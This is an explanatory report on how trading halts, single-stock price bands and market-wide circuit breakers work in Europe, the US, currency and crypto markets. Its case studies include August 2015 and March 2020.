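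European law creates no single trading halt for all exchanges. The main provision, Article 48 of MiFID II (the EU's directive on markets in financial instruments), requires each exchange to be able to stop or restrict trading after a large, rapid price move on its own market "or a related market". If an exchange that matters for a share's liquidity halts trading, it must notify its national regulator, so that regulators can decide whether to stop trading elsewhere. Coordination can therefore depend on officials contacting each other, even though some halts last only a few minutes.

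ESMA's April 2017 guidelines list what venues should consider when they calibrate a halt, such as a product's liquidity and the kinds of traders who use it, but the venues still choose the numbers. Among the venues whose rules Guillaumie and colleagues reviewed, a few had neither halts nor price limits, and only about half published the thresholds that triggered a halt. At most venues, halts averaged about four minutes, but those on Euronext Brussels averaged 12, and one on Borsa Italiana lasted 50.

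Venues also differ in whether they coordinate halts between shares and derivatives. In a 2016 survey by the World Federation of Exchanges and Goethe University Frankfurt, six of the 15 operators that had both markets and answered the question said they did. All six were outside the EU. Euronext, however, told ESMA that its derivatives halt automatically when the underlying share does.

Supporters of coordination argue that common halts would treat all venues equally and stop traders from moving to whichever venue is still open. Opponents say that reopening several venues together is technically hard, and that each exchange needs thresholds suited to its own market.

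The separate halts passed a serious test on 24 June 2016, after the UK voted to leave the EU. Venues in the ESMA sample halted 429 stocks and 33 ETFs that day, many of them several times, and Guillaumie and colleagues report no market-wide problem. In a separate analysis of that day, they found that spreads in the same shares on other venues were narrower after the halts than before, by 19 basis points on average over ten minutes. However, the market was reacting to real news, and traders had known for months when the result would come.

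Traders had no such warning of a mistaken order on 2 May 2022. According to Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, which fined Citi in 2024, a trader in London meant to sell shares worth $58 million but created an order for $444 billion. Citi's controls blocked $255 billion of it. The remaining $189 billion went to a program designed to sell it over the rest of the day. The program had sold $1.4 billion on European exchanges by the time the trader cancelled the order. Sweden's main share index briefly fell by about 8 percent.

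Under US rules, a 7 percent fall in the S&P 500 before 3:25 p.m. pauses all share trading for 15 minutes, but European venues had halts for single stocks only. The order covered hundreds of shares in many countries, so each exchange received only part of it. Citi had placed the order and could stop the selling everywhere by cancelling it. Its own checks could have stopped the whole order before any of it reached an exchange, and their failure mattered more than any difference between the exchanges' halts.

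The EU amended Article 48 in 2024 and gave member states until September 2025 to write the changes into national law. Exchanges must now be able to stop trading in emergencies as well as after sharp price moves, and must publish the principles behind their main settings for halts. The amendment also required ESMA to draft more detailed standards. Public rules should make halts easier to compare and anticipate, but the exchanges still run them separately.

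### Sterling on 7 October 2016

In currency trading, a halt in a small market can do harm when many people rely on that market's prices. Most sterling trading takes place between banks and other dealers or on electronic platforms, without a central exchange. CME runs a smaller market in sterling futures. Early in the Asian trading day on 7 October 2016, sterling fell by about 9 percent against the dollar and soon recovered much of the loss.

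As sterling fell, CME's automatic controls paused trading in sterling futures, but the rest of the currency market stayed open. *The sterling "flash event" of 7 October 2016* (Bank for International Settlements, 2017) suggests that the pauses may have led some dealers to withdraw from the larger market, because they used futures to set their prices and limit their risk. Anyone who still had to sell sterling found fewer buyers.

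The pauses cannot have started the fall, since the fall triggered them. The Bank for International Settlements found several causes, including the time of day, when few experienced traders were at work, and sales by holders of options who needed to hedge. Nobody can say how far sterling would have fallen if CME had kept its market open. Still, the case makes the sequence of events on 6 May 2010 look less reassuring, because CME's pause in the E-mini may have helped futures while making it harder to hedge shares. The timing of the rebound alone cannot rule that out. Guillaumie and colleagues mention the sterling event but caution that currency markets behave very differently from securities markets.

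### Crypto on 10–11 October 2025

Crypto exchanges have no common halt. Many customers trade with borrowed money and pledge other assets as security. If the value of those assets or of the position falls too far, the exchange's software closes the position, usually by selling. This process, called liquidation, can set off a chain reaction, much as stop-loss orders can.

On 10 October 2025, President Trump threatened a further 100 percent tariff on Chinese goods, and crypto prices plunged. The data firm CoinGlass counted more than $19 billion of liquidated positions in about a day. USDe, a token designed to be worth one dollar, fell to about 65 cents on Binance, the largest crypto exchange, but traded close to a dollar elsewhere. Binance used prices from its own order book to value the USDe that customers had pledged as collateral, so its software closed some positions because of a price well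 below the one on other venues.

If one exchange had paused trading alone, its customers could not have sold while prices kept falling elsewhere, and the exchange might have reopened with larger losses to cover. It could also have lost business to competitors that stayed open. Each exchange therefore had a reason to keep trading, even if a common pause would have been better for all of them.

A pause across all the exchanges might not have prevented the fall, because the tariff threat was a real reason for prices to drop. It could have slowed the forced sales and given arbitrageurs time to buy USDe where it was cheap. But crypto exchanges operate under different national laws, trade around the clock and have no official feed to carry a halt message. To pause together, they would first have to agree on whose prices should trigger the pause and who could order it.

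## How do price bands on single stocks work?

In 2013, US exchanges began replacing the June 2010 pilot of single-stock trading pauses with the Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD) Plan, which combines pauses with price bands that move with a share's recent price. Nearly 1,300 pauses on one morning in August 2015 showed that restarting trading after a pause was harder to get right than stopping it.

### Why bands replaced the first pauses

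Under the 2010 pilot, only a 10 percent price move could trigger a pause, so someone had to trade at the bad price first. Suppose a share trades at $25.00 and a mistaken order sells 100 shares at $20.00. The trade triggers a pause, but the seller has already lost $500, and everyone else has to stop trading the stock for at least five minutes. With a lower band at $23.75, the order cannot execute at $20.00. If buyers soon appear at $23.75 or above, trading continues without a pause.

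The exchanges filed their plan for price bands in April 2011, and the SEC approved it as a pilot on 31 May 2012 (Federal Register, *Joint Industry Plans; Order Approving, on a Pilot Basis*, 2012). The exchanges introduced the bands slowly, according to *"Limit Up-Limit Down" Pilot Plan and Associated Events*, by the SEC economists Moise and Flaherty (2017). From April 2013 the bands covered only the larger shares and some heavily traded funds, and they did not apply at the beginning or end of the day. In August the exchanges began adding the remaining shares and the first minutes of trading, and they finished in May 2014.

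### How the bands follow the price

A stock's bands depend on its reference price. At the start of the day, this is normally the opening price on the exchange that lists the stock. After that, it is based on the simple average price of eligible trades over the last five minutes. The consolidated feed's processor keeps recalculating this average, but it updates the reference price only when the average differs from the current one by at least 1 percent, and at most once every 30 seconds. If nobody trades for five minutes, the old reference price stays in effect.

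The bands are a fixed percentage above and below the reference price, rounded to the nearest cent:

band = reference price ± (reference price × percentage)

The percentage depends on the previous day's closing price and on the share's tier. Tier 1 contains the shares in the S&P 500 and Russell 1000 indices, plus exchange-traded products (ETFs and similar securities) that trade more than $2 million a day on average. Nearly everything else is in Tier 2.

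| Previous close | Tier 1 | Tier 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Above $3.00 | 5% | 10% |
| $0.75 to $3.00 | 20% | 20% |
| Below $0.75 | 75% or $0.15, whichever is less | 75% or $0.15, whichever is less |

In the last 25 minutes of the day, the percentages double for Tier 1 and for the cheaper shares in Tier 2. A leveraged fund, which aims to multiply the daily move of an index, has its bands multiplied by the same factor. A fund that aims to triple the daily move therefore has bands of 30 percent, compared with 10 percent for an ordinary Tier 2 fund.

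Because the reference price follows the market, bands limit how fast a share can fall but not how far. A Tier 1 share that starts at $25.00 and loses 25 cents every minute stays about 62 cents below its five-minute average. Even with the delay in updating the reference price, the gap stays under 5 percent, so after ten minutes the share has lost 10 percent of its value without touching a band. This is deliberate, since a share should be able to fall when there is bad news about the company.

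### From a band to a pause and a reopening

A share whose price is falling quickly enters what the plan calls a limit state when the lowest offer drops to the lower band and there is no buyer at that price. This starts the 15-second wait before a pause, and shares can still trade at the band during the wait. The same rules apply in reverse when a price rises to the upper band.

The pause ends with a reopening auction. NYSE Arca's procedure, which was designed to be consistent across the listing exchanges, limits the auction price with "auction collars" (Federal Register, 2017). After a fall, the lower collar is 5 percent below the price band that the share hit, and the upper collar is the upper price band. The exchange looks for the price at which the most shares would trade. If this price is outside the collars, or if some market orders would go unmatched, the exchange extends the pause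 by five minutes and moves the collar on that side out by the same dollar amount as the original 5 percent.

The table follows a Tier 1 share with a reference price of $25.00 through the whole process.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 11:00:00 | The bands are $23.75 and $26.25. |
| 11:00:05 | A large sell order uses up every bid down to $23.75. The next bid is $23.60, which the feed marks as unexecutable. The remaining 3,000 shares are on offer at $23.75, and the limit state begins. |
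| 11:00:20 | Buyers have taken 2,000 of the 3,000 shares. Because 1,000 are left, the listing exchange declares a pause on all venues. |
| 11:05:20 | The best match is at $22.10, below the lower collar of $22.56. The exchange extends the pause and lowers the collar to $21.37. |
| 11:10:20 | New buyers have raised the best match to $22.40. The auction takes place at that price, and the new bands are $21.28 and $23.52. |

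If buyers had taken the last 1,000 shares by 11:00:20, or the seller had withdrawn them, trading would not have paused. Most limit states end this way, without a pause. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment* (2019) cites two analyses that found that more than 90 percent of limit states ended in less than five seconds.

During the pause, the exchange also publishes the expected auction price and the number of unmatched shares, so traders can see where buyers are missing. It stops processing cancellations for the last five seconds before the auction, because otherwise a trader could place a large order to move the expected price and withdraw it at the last moment.

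A band can also obstruct trading without a pause. If the best bid is $23.60 and the lowest offer is $24.10, nobody can sell to the bidder, because the bid is below the band. But the share is not in a limit state, because the offer has not fallen to the band. Under the plan, this is a straddle state, and the listing exchange decides whether to declare a pause. Moise and Flaherty counted more than two million straddle states in Tier 2 securities in less than four months. The vast majority ended within five minutes, but more than 4,000 lasted over half an hour. Shares that rarely trade normally have a wide gap between bid and offer, so a band can obstruct trading in them even on a quiet day.

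### The morning of 24 August 2015

The hardest test of the bands during the pilot came on the morning of Monday, August 24, 2015, after Asian markets fell sharply. The main account is a research note by SEC staff, *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015). Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility* reprints its summary. E-mini futures fell by their overnight limit of 5 percent before the stock market opened, and CME paused trading in them from 9:25 to 9:30. The largest S&P 500 ETF opened 5.2 percent down, was 7.8 percent down by 9:35 and was back above its opening price by 9:40. Between 9:30 and 9:45, more than a fifth of the companies in the S&P 500 traded at least 10 percent below Friday's close.

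Order books are usually thin in the first minutes of trading, and that morning they were much thinner. The number of shares waiting near the best price was more than 70 percent below normal for the very largest companies and more than 90 percent below normal for exchange-traded products. Meanwhile, trading volume was several times its normal level, and staff concluded that much of it came from sellers who paid little attention to the previous day's prices.

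SEC staff counted 1,278 trading pauses on August 24, 2015. Exchange-traded products accounted for 1,058 of them, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. These pauses occurred in only 327 products, an average of more than three each, while about 80 percent of exchange-traded products never paused. *The ETF Stress Test of August 24, 2015*, a comment letter to the SEC, lists five back-to-back pauses between 9:30:35 and 10:00 in a single fund that holds the less volatile shares in the S&P 500.

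Part of the problem was that many of the shares inside the funds had not opened on their main exchange. The NYSE still opened shares partly by hand on volatile days, and by 9:35 it had opened only 38 percent of its S&P 500 stocks. The shares traded on other venues, but at less reliable prices, which made it risky for arbitrageurs to buy an underpriced fund and sell the shares it held. Late openings can't explain everything, because Nasdaq opened its shares electronically at 9:30, and InvestmentNews notes that the ETF tracking the Nasdaq-100 was also extremely volatile.

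Late openings also affected the market-wide halt, which required a 7 percent fall in the S&P 500. The published index used Friday's closing prices for NYSE shares that had not opened, so it never fell by more than 5.2 percent. Funds and futures based on the index fell by 7 percent or more.

*The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, by the SEC economists Gerig and Murphy (2016), compares trading in 926 unleveraged ETFs that morning with the four previous Mondays to explain why 231 of them paused at least once and the others did not. The quarter of funds with the largest jump in volume were seven times as likely to pause as the quarter with the smallest. The quarter that lost the most orders from the book were five times as likely to pause as the quarter that lost the fewest. The strongest predictor was how closely a fund normally moved with the S&P 500, with a ratio of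 21 between the top and bottom quarters, probably because investors in a hurry to get out of US shares sold the funds that track the whole market.

A fund's size, average trading volume and usual volatility did not predict whether it paused. The result for volume matters for the design of the bands, because the tiers divide unleveraged funds by average trading volume. Gerig and Murphy also report that their model perfectly separated the funds that paused from those that did not in a group of 20 similar ETFs. This is limited evidence for the model, because a model with four variables can often fit 20 cases after the fact.

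Besides the problems with the pauses, the bands let some large stocks fall a long way that morning without pausing. Six of the 41 largest companies fell more than 20 percent below Friday's close, mostly very soon after they opened, but trading paused in only one of them. The bands were twice as wide in the first 15 minutes, and they started from the opening price. A large company that closed at $100 on Friday and opened at $88 could immediately trade at $79.20, more than 20 percent below Friday's close.

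### Why the same funds kept pausing

Trading in many funds paused repeatedly because the reopening rules kept their prices too low. At NYSE Arca, where most ETFs had their main listing, the price in the auction after a pause had to be within a few percent of the last trade. For a security priced between $25 and $50, the limit was 5 percent.

Suppose a fund's holdings are worth $52 per share, but it last traded at $40 in the panic. The auction can reopen it at no more than $42.00. Buyers then bid it up to the upper band at $44.10, and trading pauses again. The next auction can go to about $46.30, which puts the new upper band at about $48.60, where trading pauses once more. The fund can trade at $52 only after that pause. The recovery takes two extra pauses, and anyone who sells during it receives less than the shares are worth. This pattern seems to have been common, as Nadig (2015) points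 out in *Key Findings on the SEC's August 24 Data Dump* that 60 percent of the pauses came while prices were rising from their lows.

Exchanges also had different reopening procedures. Other venues could resume trading a share if its listing exchange had not reopened it ten minutes after the pause began. The fund industry's association, ICI, argued that this lack of coordination may have added to the volatility. A critic quoted in InvestmentNews' *ETF scrutiny continues after chaos of Aug. 24* said the five-minute pauses were too short for the underlying markets to settle, so trading in some funds and thinly traded shares soon stopped again.

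### What the exchanges changed

The first change, the plan's tenth amendment in April 2016, replaced the reference price used when a share opened without a trade. The processor had been using the midpoint between the opening bid and offer. If a share closed at $20.00 and opened with a bid of $19.80 and a lone offer of $30.20, the midpoint was $25.00. Even with the wide opening bands of a Tier 2 share, the lowest permitted price was then $20.00, so nobody could sell at the reasonable bid of $19.80. The amendment made the previous day's closing price the reference price in such cases (FindKnowDo, *SEC Approves "Limit Up-Limit Down" Plan Amendment to Prevent Trading Pauses*). The number of pauses dropped significantly afterwards.

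The twelfth amendment, which the SEC approved in January 2017, was the direct answer to 24 August. The Federal Register's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Twelfth Amendment* (2017) sets out its main rules:

- A pause lasts until the listing exchange has reopened the share, however long that takes.
- No venue may resume trading without price bands.
- If a pause runs into the last ten minutes of the day, the share does not reopen for normal trading, and the exchange holds its closing auction instead.

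The listing exchanges adopted the widening auction collars at the same time. Under the new procedure, the $52 fund in the example might stay closed for as long as it would have under the old series of pauses, or longer. But it would reopen only once, at a price that matched buy and sell orders, and nobody would have to trade at $42 before then. Under the thirteenth amendment, approved in April 2017, the consolidated feed also publishes the auction's reference price and collars. All these changes took effect that November.

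Price bands make every trading venue depend on the listing exchange's computers, so the plan has an exception for technical faults. If the listing exchange reports that it cannot reopen a stock, other venues may resume trading it after ten minutes, with bands three times as wide as usual for the first 30 seconds.

The exchanges did not adopt an SEC advisory committee's more radical recommendation that shares in a limit state keep trading inside their bands instead of pausing. The change would have prevented repeated pauses, but it would also have removed the auction that lets a price move a long way in one step when there is real news.

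The wide bands at the open remained a problem. Exchanges had doubled the percentages between 9:30 and 9:45 because prices move most then. When the bands narrowed at 9:45, quotes that had been inside them were now outside, and more than 21 percent of all limit states and pauses occurred in the next five minutes. In 2019 the SEC approved the plan's eighteenth amendment, which ended the doubling at the open for all shares and at the close for Tier 2 shares above $3.

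The exchanges' own data suggested that narrower opening bands would have raised the number of ordinary shares entering a limit state in those 15 minutes from 1.3 to 5.5 a day, and the number of exchange-traded products from 0.5 to 1.4. The exchanges expected traders to adjust their quotes, which would prevent the increase. The SEC accepted this but asked the exchanges to check it afterwards.

### Do the bands reduce volatility?

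The eighteenth amendment also made the plan permanent, six years after it began. By then several studies had compared trading under the bands with trading in earlier periods, and their results were not fully consistent.

In *"Limit Up-Limit Down" Pilot Plan and Extraordinary Transitory Volatility*, SEC economists Hughes, Ritter and Zhang counted large price jumps and drops that soon reversed. These were less frequent under the bands than before June 2010, when single stocks had no common pause. The economists found only some evidence that the bands improved on the 2010 pilot, and that evidence depended on the method they used.

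Moise and Flaherty studied pauses and cancelled trades instead. Compared with the pilot, pauses became rarer in Tier 1 but more frequent in Tier 2. While the bands were in force all day, Tier 1 had pauses on only 18 percent of days, but Tier 2 had limit states and pauses every day. After a pause, prices tended to return to their earlier trading range. A temporary shortage of orders had therefore caused many of the pauses. A pause should help with that kind of disturbance, though prices might have recovered without one.

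The two main analyses disagree about whether the bands reduced cancelled trades. The exchanges' assessment found that cancellations had become rarer under the bands, while Moise and Flaherty found no reduction compared with the pilot. This is probably because they counted different things. The exchanges looked at days on which at least six trades in the same share were cancelled, and filtered out bad opening prices from parts of their analysis. Moise and Flaherty used every cancelled trade in their database, which does not record why a trade was cancelled. The bands may well have prevented the big clusters of trades at absurd prices without affecting everyday corrections.

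The most useful comparison comes from the early months, when only Tier 1 had bands. Trade cancellations fell significantly in both tiers during that time, so something other than the bands must have contributed. This is a problem for all the before-and-after studies, because markets may have been calmer in 2013 than in 2010.

When the SEC made the plan permanent, it gave more weight to the favourable results. It suggested that bad reference prices, which the tenth amendment had since corrected, might explain the extra pauses in Tier 2. That is plausible, and SEC economists confirmed that pauses fell after the correction. But the exchanges had not yet published any data on the new reopening auctions, and no day like 24 August had tested them. To keep gathering evidence, the SEC required quarterly statistics, an annual report and, on request, a special report after any major market event.

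The bands also depend on correct data. In June 2024, an error in the bands led to trades that the NYSE had to cancel.

### The dispute over bands for ETFs

In October 2023 the exchanges proposed a twenty-third amendment, which would have moved almost all exchange-traded products into Tier 1. For an ordinary fund priced above $3, the band would have shrunk from 10 to 5 percent. The price of a fund that holds many stocks usually moves less than the price of a single stock, so the wider band seemed to make little sense. Large asset managers, trading firms, ICI and SIFMA supported the change. Some individual investors objected that tighter bands would interfere with free price formation.

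The exchanges calculated that the tighter bands would have blocked past trades worth between $36.8 million and $711.1 million in total. They then checked whether the price came back within five or ten minutes, which would suggest that orders were temporarily short and that a band would have protected the investor. If the price didn't come back, that suggests the fund's value had changed and the band would only have delayed the trade.

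The SEC rejected the proposal on 16 September 2024. In the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Disapproving the Twenty-Third Amendment* (2024), the agency raised three main objections to the evidence:

- **The average hid most of the funds.** Of about 2,000 products in Tier 2, the 20 with the most trading accounted for 76 percent of the trades. Many were leveraged funds, which are in Tier 2 however much they trade. Results for all trades together said almost nothing about a small fund that trades a few times a day.
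- **The first test counted recoveries that had not happened.** It compared the price of a trade with the later midpoint between bid and offer. If someone sells at a bid of $9 while the offer is $11, the midpoint is $10 before and after the sale. Nothing has changed, but the test records a recovery of $1.
- **The volatility measure was too low for quiet funds.** The exchanges measured price changes from one second to the next. A trading day has 23,400 seconds, but the quotes for a typical unleveraged Tier 2 fund change only about 2,900 times. In most seconds the measured change is therefore zero.

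When the exchanges repeated the first test with midpoints on both sides, one of the recovery rates dropped from 74 to 52 percent. The SEC called this "little better than chance", but it had picked the weakest figure. The exchanges reported that prices still recovered after more than 60 percent of the trades. The 52 percent rate counts shares instead of trades, so recoveries were more common after small trades. The exchanges never calculated how much money the recoveries involved.

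The exchanges also reported that funds that had moved from Tier 2 to Tier 1 had narrower spreads and steadier quotes afterwards. This is the most direct evidence on how bands affect trading costs, but it is weak. A fund moves up because its trading volume has grown, and growing volume narrows spreads by itself, as the exchanges acknowledged. A better test would compare funds just above the $2 million threshold with funds just below it, which are similar except for their bands.

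The SEC found that the exchanges had not met their burden of proof, which does not show that tighter bands would do harm. It was concerned that a 5 percent band could cause needless pauses in small funds. When a fund has not traded for an hour, its next trade reflects an hour of news, so the price may legitimately be far from the old reference price.

The two tiers have therefore stayed. The LULD Plan website has a list of Tier 1 funds as of 1 January 2026 and still shows the twenty-third amendment as a proposal. The latest version of the plan's text dates from April 2020, when the twentieth amendment specified what the quarterly reports must contain.

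Individual exchanges have continued to change how they reopen shares after a halt. PolicyRisk's *Nasdaq Adds Price Protections for Stock Trading Halts* summarises a 2025 notice under which Nasdaq reopens a halted share only if the reopening price is within limits called collars. For most shares, the collars start at 10 percent above and below the last sale price. If the reopening price is outside them, Nasdaq waits five minutes and widens them by another 10 percentage points. After that, it widens them by 20 points every five minutes until the share can reopen.

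## How does a market-wide halt work, and how did it perform in March 2020?

The market-wide halt stops trading in all US shares and share options after a fall in a broad index. It did so four times between 9 and 18 March 2020, at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. Share trading stopped automatically each time, but CME heard about the halts on a conference call and stopped trading in its index futures manually about a minute later.

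### Finding the right trigger

US exchanges adopted market-wide halts after 19 October 1987, when the Dow fell 22.6 percent in one day. In January 1988 a presidential task force under Nicholas Brady argued that a market in such a crash will stop whether or not a halt is planned. It wrote that the disorder of the crash had amounted to "ad hoc circuit breakers", and that planned halts were far better than "chaos and system failure".

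The Brady Report's argument holds even if halts don't improve prices, as long as some falls are so severe that trading would otherwise break down. But it gives no reason to halt during a smaller fall, so the exchanges had to guess how large a fall the market could handle, and they changed their estimate several times. The table draws on the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker ("MWCB") Working Group* (2021), which the exchanges wrote with advisers from trading firms and asset managers.

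| Year | Index | Triggers | Length of halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | Dow | 250 and 400 points (12% and 19%) | 1 hour; 2 hours |
| January 1997 | Dow | 350 and 550 points (about 5.4% and 8.5%) | 30 minutes; 1 hour |
| April 1998 | Dow | 10%, 20% and 30% | 30 minutes to the rest of the day |
| 2012 | S&P 500 | 7%, 13% and 20% | 15 minutes; 15 minutes; rest of the day |

The first triggers were set in points, so they became smaller in percentage terms as the Dow rose. The exchanges raised them in January 1997, but the Dow kept climbing. At 2:36 p.m. on 27 October 1997, a fall of 350 points set off the first halt, although the Dow was down only 4.54 percent. Trading resumed half an hour later, and a further fall of 200 points set off the second halt at 3:30, which closed the market for the day.

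SEC staff concluded that the triggers were far too low. The Dow had fallen that much on 11 earlier days since 1945, and the market showed little sign in 1997 of running out of buyers. The second trigger was also so close to the first that it may have added to the selling, because traders knew that reaching it would end trading for the day.

In April 1998 the exchanges switched to percentages and set the first trigger at 10 percent, which the Dow narrowly missed on 6 May 2010. The 2012 rule put the trigger between the two earlier levels. It also replaced the Dow with the broader S&P 500, which underlies both the E-mini future and the largest ETF, so halts in the three markets are easier to coordinate. According to WatersTechnology's *SEC Modifies 'Flash Crash' Circuit Breaker Rules*, exchanges also had to recalculate the triggers daily instead of quarterly.

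A fall of 7 percent is still rare. The MWCB Working Group counted only 16 days since 1962 on which the S&P 500 dropped that far below the previous close, including the four in March 2020.

### From the index to the halt

Suppose the S&P 500 closed at 6,000 yesterday. The mechanism then works as follows:

1. Before the market opens, a processor of the consolidated feed calculates today's three triggers: 5,580, 5,220 and 4,800.
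2. From 9:30 a.m., the index provider, S&P Dow Jones Indices, publishes a new value every second, and the processor compares it with the triggers.
3. When the index reaches 5,580, the processors send out a breach message.
4. Each listing exchange stops trading in its own stocks and sends a halt message for every one of them, more than 9,000 in total. The processors pass these on and the other venues stop too. Options exchanges also halt.
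5. After 15 minutes, the listing exchanges start their reopening auctions. The other venues wait for a stock's new price bands before they trade it again.

The 7, 13 and 20 percent triggers are all measured from the previous day's close, and the first two can each fire only once a day. If the index had closed at 6,000, the first halt would come at 5,580. The index could then recover and fall back to 5,300 without another halt. Trading would stop for a further 15 minutes at 5,220 and end for the day at 4,800.

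From 3:25 p.m., only the 20 percent trigger applies. The sources on the rule don't explain this cut-off, but the closing auction is a likely reason. A stock still halted at 3:50 stays halted until that auction, as it would after a single-stock pause, according to NYSE's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024). A halt that began at 3:24 would end at 3:39, leaving 11 minutes before 3:50 to reopen thousands of stocks.

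During a halt, traders can withdraw orders and send new ones to the listing exchange. But anyone who relies on the consolidated feed sees almost no new prices, as Connault (2020) pointed out in an analysis for the exchange IEX. The exchanges' private feeds keep showing the order books, so traders who pay for them know much more about the price at which a stock will reopen.

A 20 percent fall has never triggered a halt under the present rule. In 2019, while preparing a test, the exchanges discovered that they had different plans for opening the day after such a halt. In March 2020 they agreed to open as usual, and they tested this successfully in September.

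### The four halts

The table shows when each halt began and how far the S&P 500 was below the previous day's close at its lowest point after the halt and at the end of the day.

| Date (2020) | Halt began | Later low | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.01% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.58% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.18% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.83% | −5.2% |

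On three of the four days, futures had already fallen to their overnight limit before the stock market opened. Oil prices had collapsed the night before the first halt, and the second followed the World Health Organization's declaration of a pandemic. On 16 March the halt began one second after the opening, before most S&P 500 stocks had completed an opening auction. The index slid to the trigger during normal trading only on 18 March.

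The index fell further after every halt, and on 16 March it came within one percentage point of the second trigger. Whether the halts reduced or deepened the falls is a separate question from whether the mechanism worked.

The first halt came late because, as in August 2015, the index was using the previous day's closing prices for stocks that had not yet traded. Suppose every stock is worth 7.5 percent less than yesterday, but stocks that make up 40 percent of the index have not traded. The published index is then down only 4.5 percent, so no halt occurs.

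Something similar happened on 9 March. The largest S&P 500 ETF was down 7 percent by about 9:10 a.m., before the halt rule applied. At 9:30:03 the index was down only 5.6 percent. By then, all the S&P 500 stocks listed on Nasdaq had traded, but only 200 of the 369 listed on the NYSE, where people still handled part of the opening. Connault estimated that an index based on current prices would have triggered the halt at 9:30:01, four minutes before trading actually stopped.

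After August 2015, S&P Dow Jones Indices began using trades from all venues instead of waiting for a trade on the listing exchange, but this change helps only once a stock has traded somewhere.

A trigger based on the ETF or on E-mini futures would avoid the delay. The MWCB Working Group rejected this idea because a single order imbalance can distort the price of one product. On 21 December 2020 a burst of orders pushed the S&P 500 ETF from about $365 to $378.46 and back to $367.50 in less than a second. A similar drop on a day when the market had already fallen sharply could halt all trading by mistake. The index is slower to reflect price changes in the first minutes of trading, but it is much harder to move by accident.

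The price bands on single stocks gave almost no warning of the market-wide halts. Only three S&P 500 stocks had paused before the halt on 9 March, one on 18 March and none on the other two days. This is partly because the bands start from the opening price, so they don't account for overnight falls. The two controls therefore detect different problems, and a market could need either one when the other has not been triggered.

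### What stopped on time and what lagged

Trading in all 9,000-odd securities and about 900,000 series of options stopped promptly on all four days, with small delays as the messages passed from one exchange to the next. Connault found that NYSE Arca executed a trade of 100 eBay shares more than 60 milliseconds after Nasdaq, which lists eBay, had stopped trading. He considered such delays largely harmless.

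The longest delay was in futures. CME did not subscribe to the consolidated feed, so it never received the breach message. On each of the four days, as the index approached the trigger, the NYSE set up a conference call with the other exchanges, the regulators and the clearinghouses. When NYSE staff announced the halt, CME staff manually halted trading on their exchange. About 4,400 contracts in index futures and related options traded during these delays, and CME let all of them stand. That is a small number compared with the nearly 50,000 E-mini contracts that traded each minute at the height of the 2010 crash.

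The options exchanges instead cancelled about 5,000 trades reported after the halts had begun, some 4,800 of them on Nasdaq's exchanges. The two policies can conflict when one trade hedges another. Suppose a firm sold put options, which gain value when the market falls, a few seconds after a halt began, and sold futures to offset the risk. The options exchange cancels the first trade, but CME keeps the second. The firm is left with a bet that the market will fall further, which it cannot close until futures reopen.

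CME's delay could also be longer in a more sudden crash. In March 2020 everyone could see the halts coming, and the call was already open when the index reached the trigger. The steepest part of the fall on 6 May 2010 took about five minutes. In a fall that fast, staff might still be joining the call when share trading stopped.

Reopening went smoothly overall. Every S&P 500 stock was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. Reopening was fastest on 18 March, when all of the stocks had been trading before the halt. Some traders were unsure at first about the exchanges' differing rules for entering and cancelling orders, but they had learned the rules by the later halts.

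The halts also tested the widening auction collars that exchanges had introduced after August 2015. In March 2020, NYSE Arca and Cboe used these collars, but Nasdaq did not yet use them after market-wide halts. Exchange-traded products that reopened with the collars were less likely to pause again within half an hour than those that reopened without them. The exchanges list different products, so the collars may not explain the whole difference. Nasdaq has since adopted them.

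The MWCB Working Group concluded that the mechanism had "worked as intended". The exchanges were judging their own system, but others can check the times and trade counts against market records. Connault also found that trading had stopped and resumed in an orderly way. He was less sure that a halt needs to last 15 minutes, since a computer can run an auction much faster. The extra time is useful only if people use it to make decisions. He saw some signs of this, such as large groups of orders that disappeared at once while the market was otherwise quiet, but he thought traders could judge it better.

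### What changed after March 2020

In March 2020, futures resumed trading at the same time as shares, according to a summary on the legal news site JD Supra. Since 12 October 2020, CME has reopened its main index futures ten minutes into a halt, five minutes before the share auctions can begin. This lets traders see a current price for the whole market before they decide what to bid for individual stocks.

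On the same date, CME widened the overnight limit on share-index futures from 5 to 7 percent. Under the old limit, the futures price could not show whether traders expected a fall of 5 percent or 10. Now, a future stuck at the 7 percent limit before 9:30 is a clear sign that a halt may follow. CME also added a narrower limit of 3.5 percent that moves with the price overnight.

The MWCB Working Group also considered changing how halts work near the opening, either by starting to measure declines at 9:45 or by using a higher trigger for the first 15 minutes. After 9 March, some members of an earlier task force had doubted that such early halts made sense, but they changed their minds as more halts followed. The group kept the rule because the first minutes are often the most volatile and because the next shock might arrive at 9:29, without a night for traders to prepare.

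It recommended that the 2012 rule, which the exchanges had so far run as a pilot, become permanent without changes. Nasdaq's 2026 *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Frequently Asked Questions* lists the same three triggers and 15-minute halt.

The group also wanted more firms to take part in testing. The feed's processors test the halt messages four times a year, and since 2018 the NYSE has required the member firms it designates for a given year to join at least one of that year's tests. The group asked the other exchanges to adopt this rule and to make firms confirm that they can receive the halt and restart messages, or that they have tried to. It also identified the index calculation as a single point of failure. S&P Dow Jones Indices runs the calculation in three data centres but had no fully independent backup. The company said it planned to set one up.

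None of the four final recommendations dealt with CME's reliance on a phone call. That is surprising, because the call caused the longest delay of the four days and an automatic connection to the feed seems an obvious remedy.

### No US halt since March 2020

As of early December 2026, there appears to have been no US market-wide halt since 18 March 2020. A June 2026 review by FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting company, listed only the 1997 event and the four halts of March 2020. On one day in April 2025, when President Trump's tariffs shook the market, the S&P 500 was down as much as 3.6 percent in early trading (The Express Tribune, *Trump tariffs rattle markets, S&P 500 eyes 7% circuit breaker threshold*). On 20 November 2026, doubts about spending on AI pushed the index down 3.7 percent (NDTV Profit, *Nasdaq 100 Has Worst Week Since 2020 On AI Drama*). Both falls were little more than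 half the 7 percent needed to trigger a halt.

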